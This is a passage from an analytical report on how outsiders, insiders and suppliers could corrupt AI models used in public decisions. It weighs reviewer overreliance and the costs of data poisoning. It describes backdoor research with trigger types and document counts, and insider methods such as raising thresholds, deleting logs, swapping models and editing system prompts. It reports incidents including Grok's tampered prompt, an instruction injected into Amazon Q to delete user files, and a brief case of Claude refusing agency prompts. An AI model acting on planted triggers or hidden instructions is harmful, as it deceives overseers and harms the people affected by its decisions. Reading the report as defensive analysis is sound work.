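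The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality. An attacker could therefore make such a model worse without greatly reducing the model's influence over them. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide claims. Eligibility officials, who have more training in the rules, might resist bad suggestions more.

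*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often people adopted a model's suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They filtered out some bad advice, but not much. With an effective authority of 0.61, the model in the tender example would still have a break-even rate of 58%.

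### Overruling the model too often

People reject good advice too. When Gosciak and colleagues gave caseworkers chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate, the caseworkers got only 76% of the questions right. On hard questions, even caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau," in which human accuracy stops rising in step with the chatbot's.

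Frequent overruling reduces the attacker's gain, but the agency also loses a lot of good advice unless reviewers can tell it from bad. Officials who reject a fifth of recommendations at random reduce the attacker's gain by a fifth, but they also discard a fifth of the model's correct advice. An agency worried about tampering therefore shouldn't just tell its staff to disagree more.

People can also overrule a model more often in one direction than the other. Green describes judges who detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Such judges would resist someone who corrupted the algorithm to get a defendant released much more than someone who corrupted it to get a rival locked up.

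### Why attackers can get past a reviewer who catches mistakes

Accidental errors can turn up anywhere, and some are absurd enough for a tired official to notice. An attacker can avoid absurd results by changing only close decisions. If two bids deserve scores of 81 and 80, a corrupted model can swap the scores, and an official who reads both bids carefully may still find the ranking reasonable.

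Wilson, Sim and colleagues came close to testing this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview, with four minutes for each set of résumés. The White and non-White candidates being compared were similarly qualified, and people chose both groups equally often when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Their choices matched the AI's preferences when its bias was moderate and fell slightly short of them when it was severe. According to HR Dive, lead author Kyra Wilson said that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. An attacker who wanted to avoid attention would presumably choose a moderate bias.

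In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI assistant and also found that plausible mistakes did the most harm. Their 450 participants in Germany, who were not legal experts, had to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. The assistant's wrong suggestions named a law that was closely related to the right one, too broad, or irrelevant. Accuracy fell most when the suggested law was closely related.

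Even so, confining an attacker to close calls reduces what they can gain. Suppose that only 40 of the 200 tenders are close, that officials would catch tampering in any of the others, and that they approve 95% of the model's rankings in the close ones. The expected gain falls from €4.75 million to €950,000, and the break-even rate from 69% to 29%. A signature protects best where most cases have a clear right answer, and much less in a grant programme that receives many more good proposals than it can fund, because most of the decisions that matter there are close.

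Close calls are also hard to investigate one at a time, since each decision is defensible on its own. The favouritism shows up only when someone compares many decisions, which an official working through a pile of files rarely does.

A tampered model can also write the justification for its recommendation. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect advice, and evidence that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. An official who checks a ranking by reading the model's reasons for it is still relying on the model.

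### When review does lower the prize

Officials can protect their judgement by making a decision before they see the model's. This reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, summarised in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), but people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. Deciding first also helps against tampering, because it leaves a record of what officials thought on their own. If they split evenly on close tenders while the model keeps choosing the same company, the record will show it. But deciding every case twice uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

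An approach that takes less effort is to have the model give arguments for and against several options without recommending one. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, participants who saw such arguments chose the right law 74% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 46% for those who saw a single recommendation with a reason. The researchers had given the wrong law the stronger arguments and played down the alternatives, so the method helped even when the assistant was slanted. It helped more against closely related wrong answers than against irrelevant ones. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with this method and 204 with a single recommendation. A real attacker could go further and have the model leave out the best option.

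Reviewers also need to see the evidence. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI's work to human raters. Showing raters the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict was the only method that helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that still gives a verdict but makes it easy to check. It recommends whether a debt case meets each legal requirement and links to passages in the court file. The software confirms that each quotation appears in the file before showing it. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often on average and took 26% less time. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. When a company asked for more than its original complaint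 allowed, assisted students caught the problem 94% of the time and unassisted students 61%, though there were only 18 such requests.

The assistant saved the most time where the students would otherwise have searched many pages for a fact. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research that fits this result, showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. But verified quotations only prevent a model from inventing evidence. A corrupted model could quote a tender accurately and leave out the page that should disqualify the bidder, so the reviewer still needs the whole file and enough time to look through it.

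People check less when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who reviewed an AI's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In Los Angeles, raising the review from four minutes to 14 for 30,000 cases would take 5,000 more hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees. Spending 14 minutes on each claim that Brazil's benefits agency, INSS, closed automatically in the first half of 2025 would have required about 150 full-time staff. A court might well find the money for three more people, but needing 150 would remove much of the agency's reason for automating.

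Extra time won't help if disagreement is dangerous for the official. The Polish clerks had a button for refusing the computer's result and were afraid to use it. If a manager asks for an explanation only when an official departs from the model, signing is always the safer choice. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would reduce that imbalance, although staff may soon start pasting in the same sentence every time.

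Green argues that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit their case to democratic public review. An agency could gather that evidence much as Gosciak and colleagues did, by running a trial that includes some wrong recommendations and counting how many of them its staff reject. The agency would learn about tampering only if it planted the wrong recommendations in close cases and kept the usual caseload and time limits.

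## How much does it cost to poison a model's training data?

The tender example assumed that corrupting the ministry's model costs €100,000. Nobody has published a price for tampering with a government's language model, but researchers have measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor and how likely such text is to reach a training dataset. If the cost rose steeply with a model's size or authority, it could offset the attacker's larger gain.

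Giving a model more authority does not by itself raise the cost of poisoning it. The same planted text has the same effect on the weights whether a ministry later uses the model to sort letters or to award contracts. Authority may raise the cost indirectly if governments reserve important decisions for models whose developers vet their data carefully. Model size could matter more, because larger models train on more data, and until recently researchers mostly assumed that the amount of poison had to grow with the amount of data.

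### A fixed share or a fixed number of documents

Early work measured the poisoning required as a share of the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the price of the domain-buying attack that NIST describes for ten image datasets. An attacker who spent $60 on expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets. Known attacks often needed only 0.01%, although some assumed that the attacker could also change the captions, which buying a domain does not allow.

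In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the language models' pretraining data in most of their experiments. One attack, which made the models produce gibberish, still worked at 0.001%. They trained the models on only 5% of the data used in a full run.

A fixed share becomes expensive as models grow. Suppose an attack needs a share $f$ of a dataset of $T$ tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and each poisoned document contains $L$ tokens. The attacker then needs

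$$n = \frac{fT}{L}$$

documents. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter, or weight, so $n$ rises in proportion to the size of the model. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, $n$ stays the same however large $T$ becomes. The table compares the two assumptions for documents of 1,680 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at a fixed count of 250 |
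|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 10 trillion | about 6 million | 250 |

The evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes mainly from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random, and repeated each combination three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data.

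The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

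Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with varying proportions of poisoned data. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they then trained the model on clean data only, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

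These results remove one reason to think that large models are safe, but poisoning them may not be much easier than previously thought. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited less by how many documents they needed than by the difficulty of getting any into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

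A fixed count also probably doesn't apply to sabotage that makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026) trained small models on randomly corrupted data and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality approximately followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data and $C$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. They needed larger shares of poisoned data than researchers use for backdoors, so planting a hidden trigger probably takes much less poisoned data than making a model worse overall.

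### Can a backdoor survive post-training?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, which Souly and colleagues had not done. They planted a much more dangerous behaviour, which was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out users' requests by running commands on a computer.

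The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone at that company. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

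| Model size | Success with the ordinary file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. When the tasks did not contain the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so a government department that checked only whether the agent performed its tasks well would have had no reason to reject it.

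Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an intruder who needs to get into one computer in a large agency. It overstates what a corrupt bidder could achieve, because the bidder gets only one attempt per contract if the model scores each tender once. If every prompt is equally vulnerable and the chance of success on one attempt is $r$, the chance of at least one success in 32 is $1-(1-r)^{32}$. A result of 92.7% then corresponds to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The average success rates per attempt are higher than this if some prompts are more vulnerable than others.

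The attack also used far more poison than the 250-document figure suggests. At the document lengths used, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts on the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger. In a run with 0.1% poison, the agent issued the command at least once on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rate was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents, it was 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attributed this drop to noise, since they trained just one model at each level. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger at these lower levels.

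The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. The 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, while the 2,500 produced a harmful action that rarely occurred after post-training. The finding that a fixed number of documents is enough therefore does not necessarily apply to every kind of tampering.

The larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiment learned more from the same amount of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, which also found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. The attacker's cost might therefore fall for some backdoors as models grow. But models with 4 billion parameters are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and nobody has published the same experiment on models as large as those governments buy.

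### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data to a poisoned training set makes the poison more effective. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the new copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

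Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine two features, the number task and the name Michael. With only those examples, the model has no way to tell which feature goes with speaking German, and it tends to attribute the effect to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the name, so the model learns to associate German with Michael. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for how much of the planted trait appears when the trigger is present:

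$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.06, so the attacker needs a minimum amount of poison. In the German experiment that minimum was about 500 examples.

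The clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen its effect. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Adding clean data also had a smaller effect on more worrying behaviour. In a test that used examples of a model gaming its grading, the share of harmful or hostile answers when the trigger was present rose from 6.7% with poison alone to 15.7% with clean examples mixed in.

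These were fine-tuning experiments on small models, and other researchers have found that clean data weakens an attack. Clarke and colleagues mention a study of training on human preferences in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests. Even so, their own result undermines a natural way of checking a dataset, which is to train a model on it alone. A ministry that tested a contractor's dataset this way could find nothing wrong, and the backdoor could appear once a developer combined the dataset with similar clean material.

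### How much planted text gets through collection and filtering?

An outsider also has to get the text into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page would end up in a model's pretraining data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their planted comments into saved copies of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of these comments, and the filters for an open dataset called Dolma 3 let through 5.5% of the pages that remained. The chance of getting through all three stages is

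$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. For the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker would have to try about 385 million pages and post some 13 million comments, which website owners would be much more likely to notice.

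Even the first figure is probably too low for the gibberish attack. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so each carried perhaps a thirtieth as much text as one of Souly and colleagues' documents. The estimate also relies on one set of filters, and the leading developers may use stricter ones. But filters for spam and bad writing aren't specifically designed to detect poison, and pages with planted comments passed only slightly less often than pages with ordinary comments.

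Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims planted to change a model's beliefs. The gibberish used to demonstrate the fixed count may therefore be easier to remove than a plausible-looking opinion about a company.

Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They also warn that an attacker could more easily flood the available text in a language with little written online. This would concern a small country whose ministries work in its own language, even if it bought its model from a large foreign developer.

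To defend against altered web pages, Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset publishers distribute a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone who downloads it later can tell whether it has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. It detects when someone has bought an expired domain and swapped the contents, but not when a page was already poisoned before the publisher first recorded it. For datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia, where an attacker could make an edit just before the copy, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or waiting for moderators to undo bad edits.

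Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This helps only if the developer can recognise the poison. Draganov, Dur and colleagues built an attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend that developers also examine the trained model.

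### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. They say that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), published by 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models.

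Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. According to the post, a prompt that referred to this work got DeepSeek's R1 to drop its restrictions without searching the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the collection. They also cited a July 2024 prediction that text planted online would take about six months to affect new models.

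The evidence for this is weak. The post doesn't show that the collection was in R1's training data, compare R1 with a version trained without it, or include any confirmation from DeepSeek. The prompt may have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, or R1 may have learned about Pliny from the many other people who discussed the jailbreaks online. Even if the explanation is right, R1 ignored its safety rules when someone asked it to. That would show that one person's public writing can affect a commercial model, but not that the person could make the model favour someone in decisions about other people.

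### Could an outsider steer a public decision?

Producing gibberish or running a fixed command is much simpler than favouring one bidder by a few points while giving sensible reasons. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether poisoning can plant behaviour as durably when that behaviour can't be reduced to a memorised string. The narrow secret loyalty described earlier was closer to this kind of behaviour, but the researchers installed it through fine-tuning, which outsiders can rarely access.

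Graf and colleagues ran the closest test of whether an outsider can influence a procurement-like choice. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted preferences between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Before post-training, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised this figure for the largest model from 52.5% to 71.5%. After post-training on clean data, it was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. About 40% of the bias remained in the smallest model, compared with less than 15% in the two largest.

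Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with backdoors surviving post-training better in larger models. The two teams used different poison, post-training and measures of success, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a model that scores tenders. Graf and colleagues' bias had no trigger, and clean post-training may erode a general preference more easily than a response to a specific signal. If so, an outsider would be more likely to succeed with a backdoor, but would need to know what the model's inputs would look like.

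Even a small bias might be worth something to an attacker. Suppose it won the corrupt bidder in the tender example 3% of the contracts, at an authority of 0.9. The expected gain would be €270,000 and the break-even detection rate about 7.5%, compared with 68% when the attack has a 50% chance of working. Much of the incentive in that example therefore depends on the 50% success rate, which no outsider has been shown to achieve for this kind of decision.

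False facts may be easier to plant than preferences. A summary by a US health agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), describes an experiment in which Alber, Yang and colleagues added medical misinformation to a popular training dataset. A later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The researchers could detect 91.9% of the harmful answers by checking them against a database of medical knowledge. A benefits agency could perhaps check a model's answers against its eligibility rules in a similar way, but there is no database of correct answers for ranking two good tenders.

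Outsiders also have to plant the text before a developer collects its data, often without knowing which model a ministry will buy or how the ministry will use it. A bidder interested in one procurement round would probably find this too uncertain. An intelligence service could poison text now in the hope of influencing several future models, and could accept that most attempts would fail.

### Fewer examples at the later stages

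Poisoning post-training data avoids some of these problems. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

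Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, needed only about 50 poisoned examples to plant a trigger in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. None of the planted answers contained anything harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would have found little. When the trigger appeared, the Llama models often gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 usually agreed to the request and then stopped.

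Fifty poisoned examples would cost almost nothing to write. Getting them into a private dataset is expensive for an outsider, who might break in or bribe a contractor who supplies the data. Someone who already works on the dataset would avoid both expenses.

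## What can insiders and suppliers do that outsiders cannot?

An insider can often change a government model's decisions without poisoning any data, because the people who train, host and operate the model already control most of what determines its output. Some of them can change a decision by editing a number or a line of text.

### What each role can alter

| Role | What this person can alter | Whose decisions change |
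|---|---|---|
| Post-training staff at the developer | Example answers, the scoring of answers, the filters that screen data | Everyone who uses the model |
| Staff who release or host the model | Which version of the model runs | Every office that uses that copy |
| Contractor who adapts the model for an agency | Fine-tuning data, connected software | The contractor's clients |
| System administrator at the agency | System prompt, decision thresholds, logs | One agency |
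| Official who prepares the files | Which cases the model receives, and what is in them | Individual cases |

A decision threshold is the score at which software treats a case differently. Suppose a ministry admits bids to the final round if the model gives them at least 70 points out of 100. An administrator who knows that a friend's company scored 78 and its two rivals 71 and 73 can eliminate both rivals by raising the threshold to 75, without tampering with the model or its scores.

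Deleting or editing logs lowers the chance of detection without changing any decision. In the tender example, with an authority of 0.9, the attack is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 68%. If investigators would catch the attacker 75% of the time with complete logs and 40% of the time without them, deleting the logs makes an unprofitable attack profitable.

An official who prepares files can leave out a rival's attachment or send a friend's application to be decided by hand. Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so the official could run a tender through the model several times and keep the result they prefer. If a weak bid comes first in one run out of five on average, it has a 67% chance of coming first at least once in five runs. None of these methods changes the model, so testing the model would not detect them.

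Someone who controls deployment can train a poisoned copy of the model separately and put it in place of the real one. Vetting the original training data, however carefully, doesn't prevent this, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. They suggest regularly comparing the running model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with that of the approved version. This is much harder during training, when the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

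Banerjee and Aarne also point out that a doctored system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. So an outsider might plant the backdoor, and a bribed administrator could activate it years later by adding an odd phrase to the prompt.

### Why inside access is cheaper and more precise

Filters that screen training data hinder outsiders much more than insiders. Suppose 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor and the filters catch 99.9% of poisoned text. By Banerjee and Aarne's reasoning, an outsider would have to get 250,000 poisoned documents into the collected data. An insider who has studied the filters might need to write only 250, or could weaken the filters instead.

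An insider also knows which model the data is for and can train a test copy to see whether the poison works. The simplest method's main weakness is that the trigger appears in plain text in the training examples, where a colleague or a filter might spot it. In a blog post, Banerjee describes experiments that avoided this. Researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and it adopted a Hitler persona. They trained another model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it took on the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although the training data contained no examples of this behavior.

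Models can also pass on traits through data that looks unrelated, as in the experiment with number lists and German answers. Banerjee notes that this works only if both models come from the same base model. Outsiders rarely have a copy of a leading developer's base model, but the developer's staff use it every day, often to generate new training data.

In the payoff model, these advantages let an insider tolerate a much higher risk of detection than an outsider can. Suppose an administrator can rig the tender model with €5,000 worth of effort and a 95% chance of success, and faces the same €2 million penalty as before. The administrator breaks even at a detection rate of 32% when the model's authority is 0.1, and 81% when it is 0.9. The outsider in the earlier example, whose planted bias won 3% of the contracts, would break even at about 7.5% when authority is 0.9, and would lose money at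 0.1 even with no risk of being caught.

Insiders usually have more to lose, though, and investigators have a shorter list of suspects. If losing a career and going to prison were equivalent to losing €4 million, the administrator's break-even rate at 0.9 would fall to 68%. It is unclear how severe the legal penalty would be in practice. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the two researchers know of no court ruling on whether it covers employees who corrupt a model they were allowed to work on.

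### The changes to Grok's instructions

Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has published millions of articles designed for AI developers' web crawlers to collect. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. The clearest success by an outsider in Banerjee's post was accidental. xAI's Grok 4 had trained on so many of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks from the social network X that typing "!Pliny" removed its restrictions. Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had deliberately poisoned code repositories, but Banerjee's later report with Aarne says Pliny did.

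By contrast, a single edit to a system prompt changed Grok's political answers overnight. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

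For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. Users noticed because the replies were public and off topic. xAI reversed the change and said the next day that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

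It was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI gave the same explanation both times.

After the May incident, xAI promised more checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The public has only xAI's statement as evidence that the change was unauthorised.

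Public prompts let outsiders look for slanted instructions, but only if the published text matches what the company is running. They also don't prevent the company from choosing bad instructions. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's published prompts had included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed it that week, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. An insider who edits a prompt can therefore get a cruder result than intended.

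The May edit to Grok's prompt was easy to notice because it affected public conversations on every subject. A more careful insider could instruct a model that scores tenders to give one company an extra two points in close contests, and each losing bidder would see only its own result. The Grok incidents show that prompt tampering is quick and easy, but they give little evidence of how long a subtle version would last.

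### From base model to public office

A government model usually passes through several organisations. After the developer trains it, a contractor may fine-tune it on an agency's past cases and build an application around it. The application relies on open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that anyone can use. A cloud company runs everything on its own computers.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single organisation can realistically vet all the datasets and ready-made models it uses. It is the final report of a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme concentrated on checking finished models because buyers often have little or no information about how a supplier trained them.

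What a supplier can alter after delivery depends on who runs the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes one arrangement in unusual detail. Anthropic provides its Claude models to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read what users type. Anthropic cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before using it.

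Under this arrangement, the supplier can tamper only before it hands over a new version. The agency can compare hashes to confirm that it is running the model it received, but a matching hash doesn't show that the model was clean when the supplier sent it. The hosting company and the agency's own administrators still have daily access.

Agencies that use a supplier's commercial service depend on it more. The court describes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. The incident shows that settings a supplier chose for the general public can affect a government agency's work.

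### XZ Utils and the patient infiltrator

The best-documented infiltration of a software supplier targeted XZ Utils and did not involve AI. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements.

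In 2022, several accounts with almost no other online history complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow and urged Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Over the following months, Jia Tan gained the right to change the code directly and then to publish new versions.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version that contained a backdoor. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in compressed files that looked like test data. The official download included a script that inserted the code when someone built the software. The script was missing from the public repository, so a volunteer reviewing the code there would not have found the step that activated the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor affected the program that administrators use to log in remotely and let anyone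 with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by chance while testing other software. He noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had been in circulation for about five weeks and had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

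Jia Tan began as an outsider and became an insider through more than two years of real work. This probably took far more effort than poisoning some web pages, but it could have given access to a large share of the world's servers. An intruder with that access to the computers running a government model could replace the model, edit its prompt or delete its logs, and checks on the model's training data would not help against any of these.

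### An attack on an AI coding assistant

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with the code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The extension had nearly a million installs. According to Amazon's security bulletin, one of its automated build systems used an access token, a kind of password for software, that had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

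The added code contained an instruction in ordinary English for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had prevented the code from running, and replaced the version with a clean one. Because the attacker had not changed the underlying model, a hash check of the weights would have found nothing wrong. A second person reading each change before release would probably have caught the instruction.

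The attacker needed only one badly configured token to get code into an official release, whereas Jia Tan had spent years earning the same ability. A government that assumes only patient spies can compromise its suppliers would overestimate how difficult an attack is. But both attacks did little damage, because of luck or the attacker's own mistakes. Known cases may be unrepresentative, because successful tampering is less likely to become public.

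### When the order comes from the top

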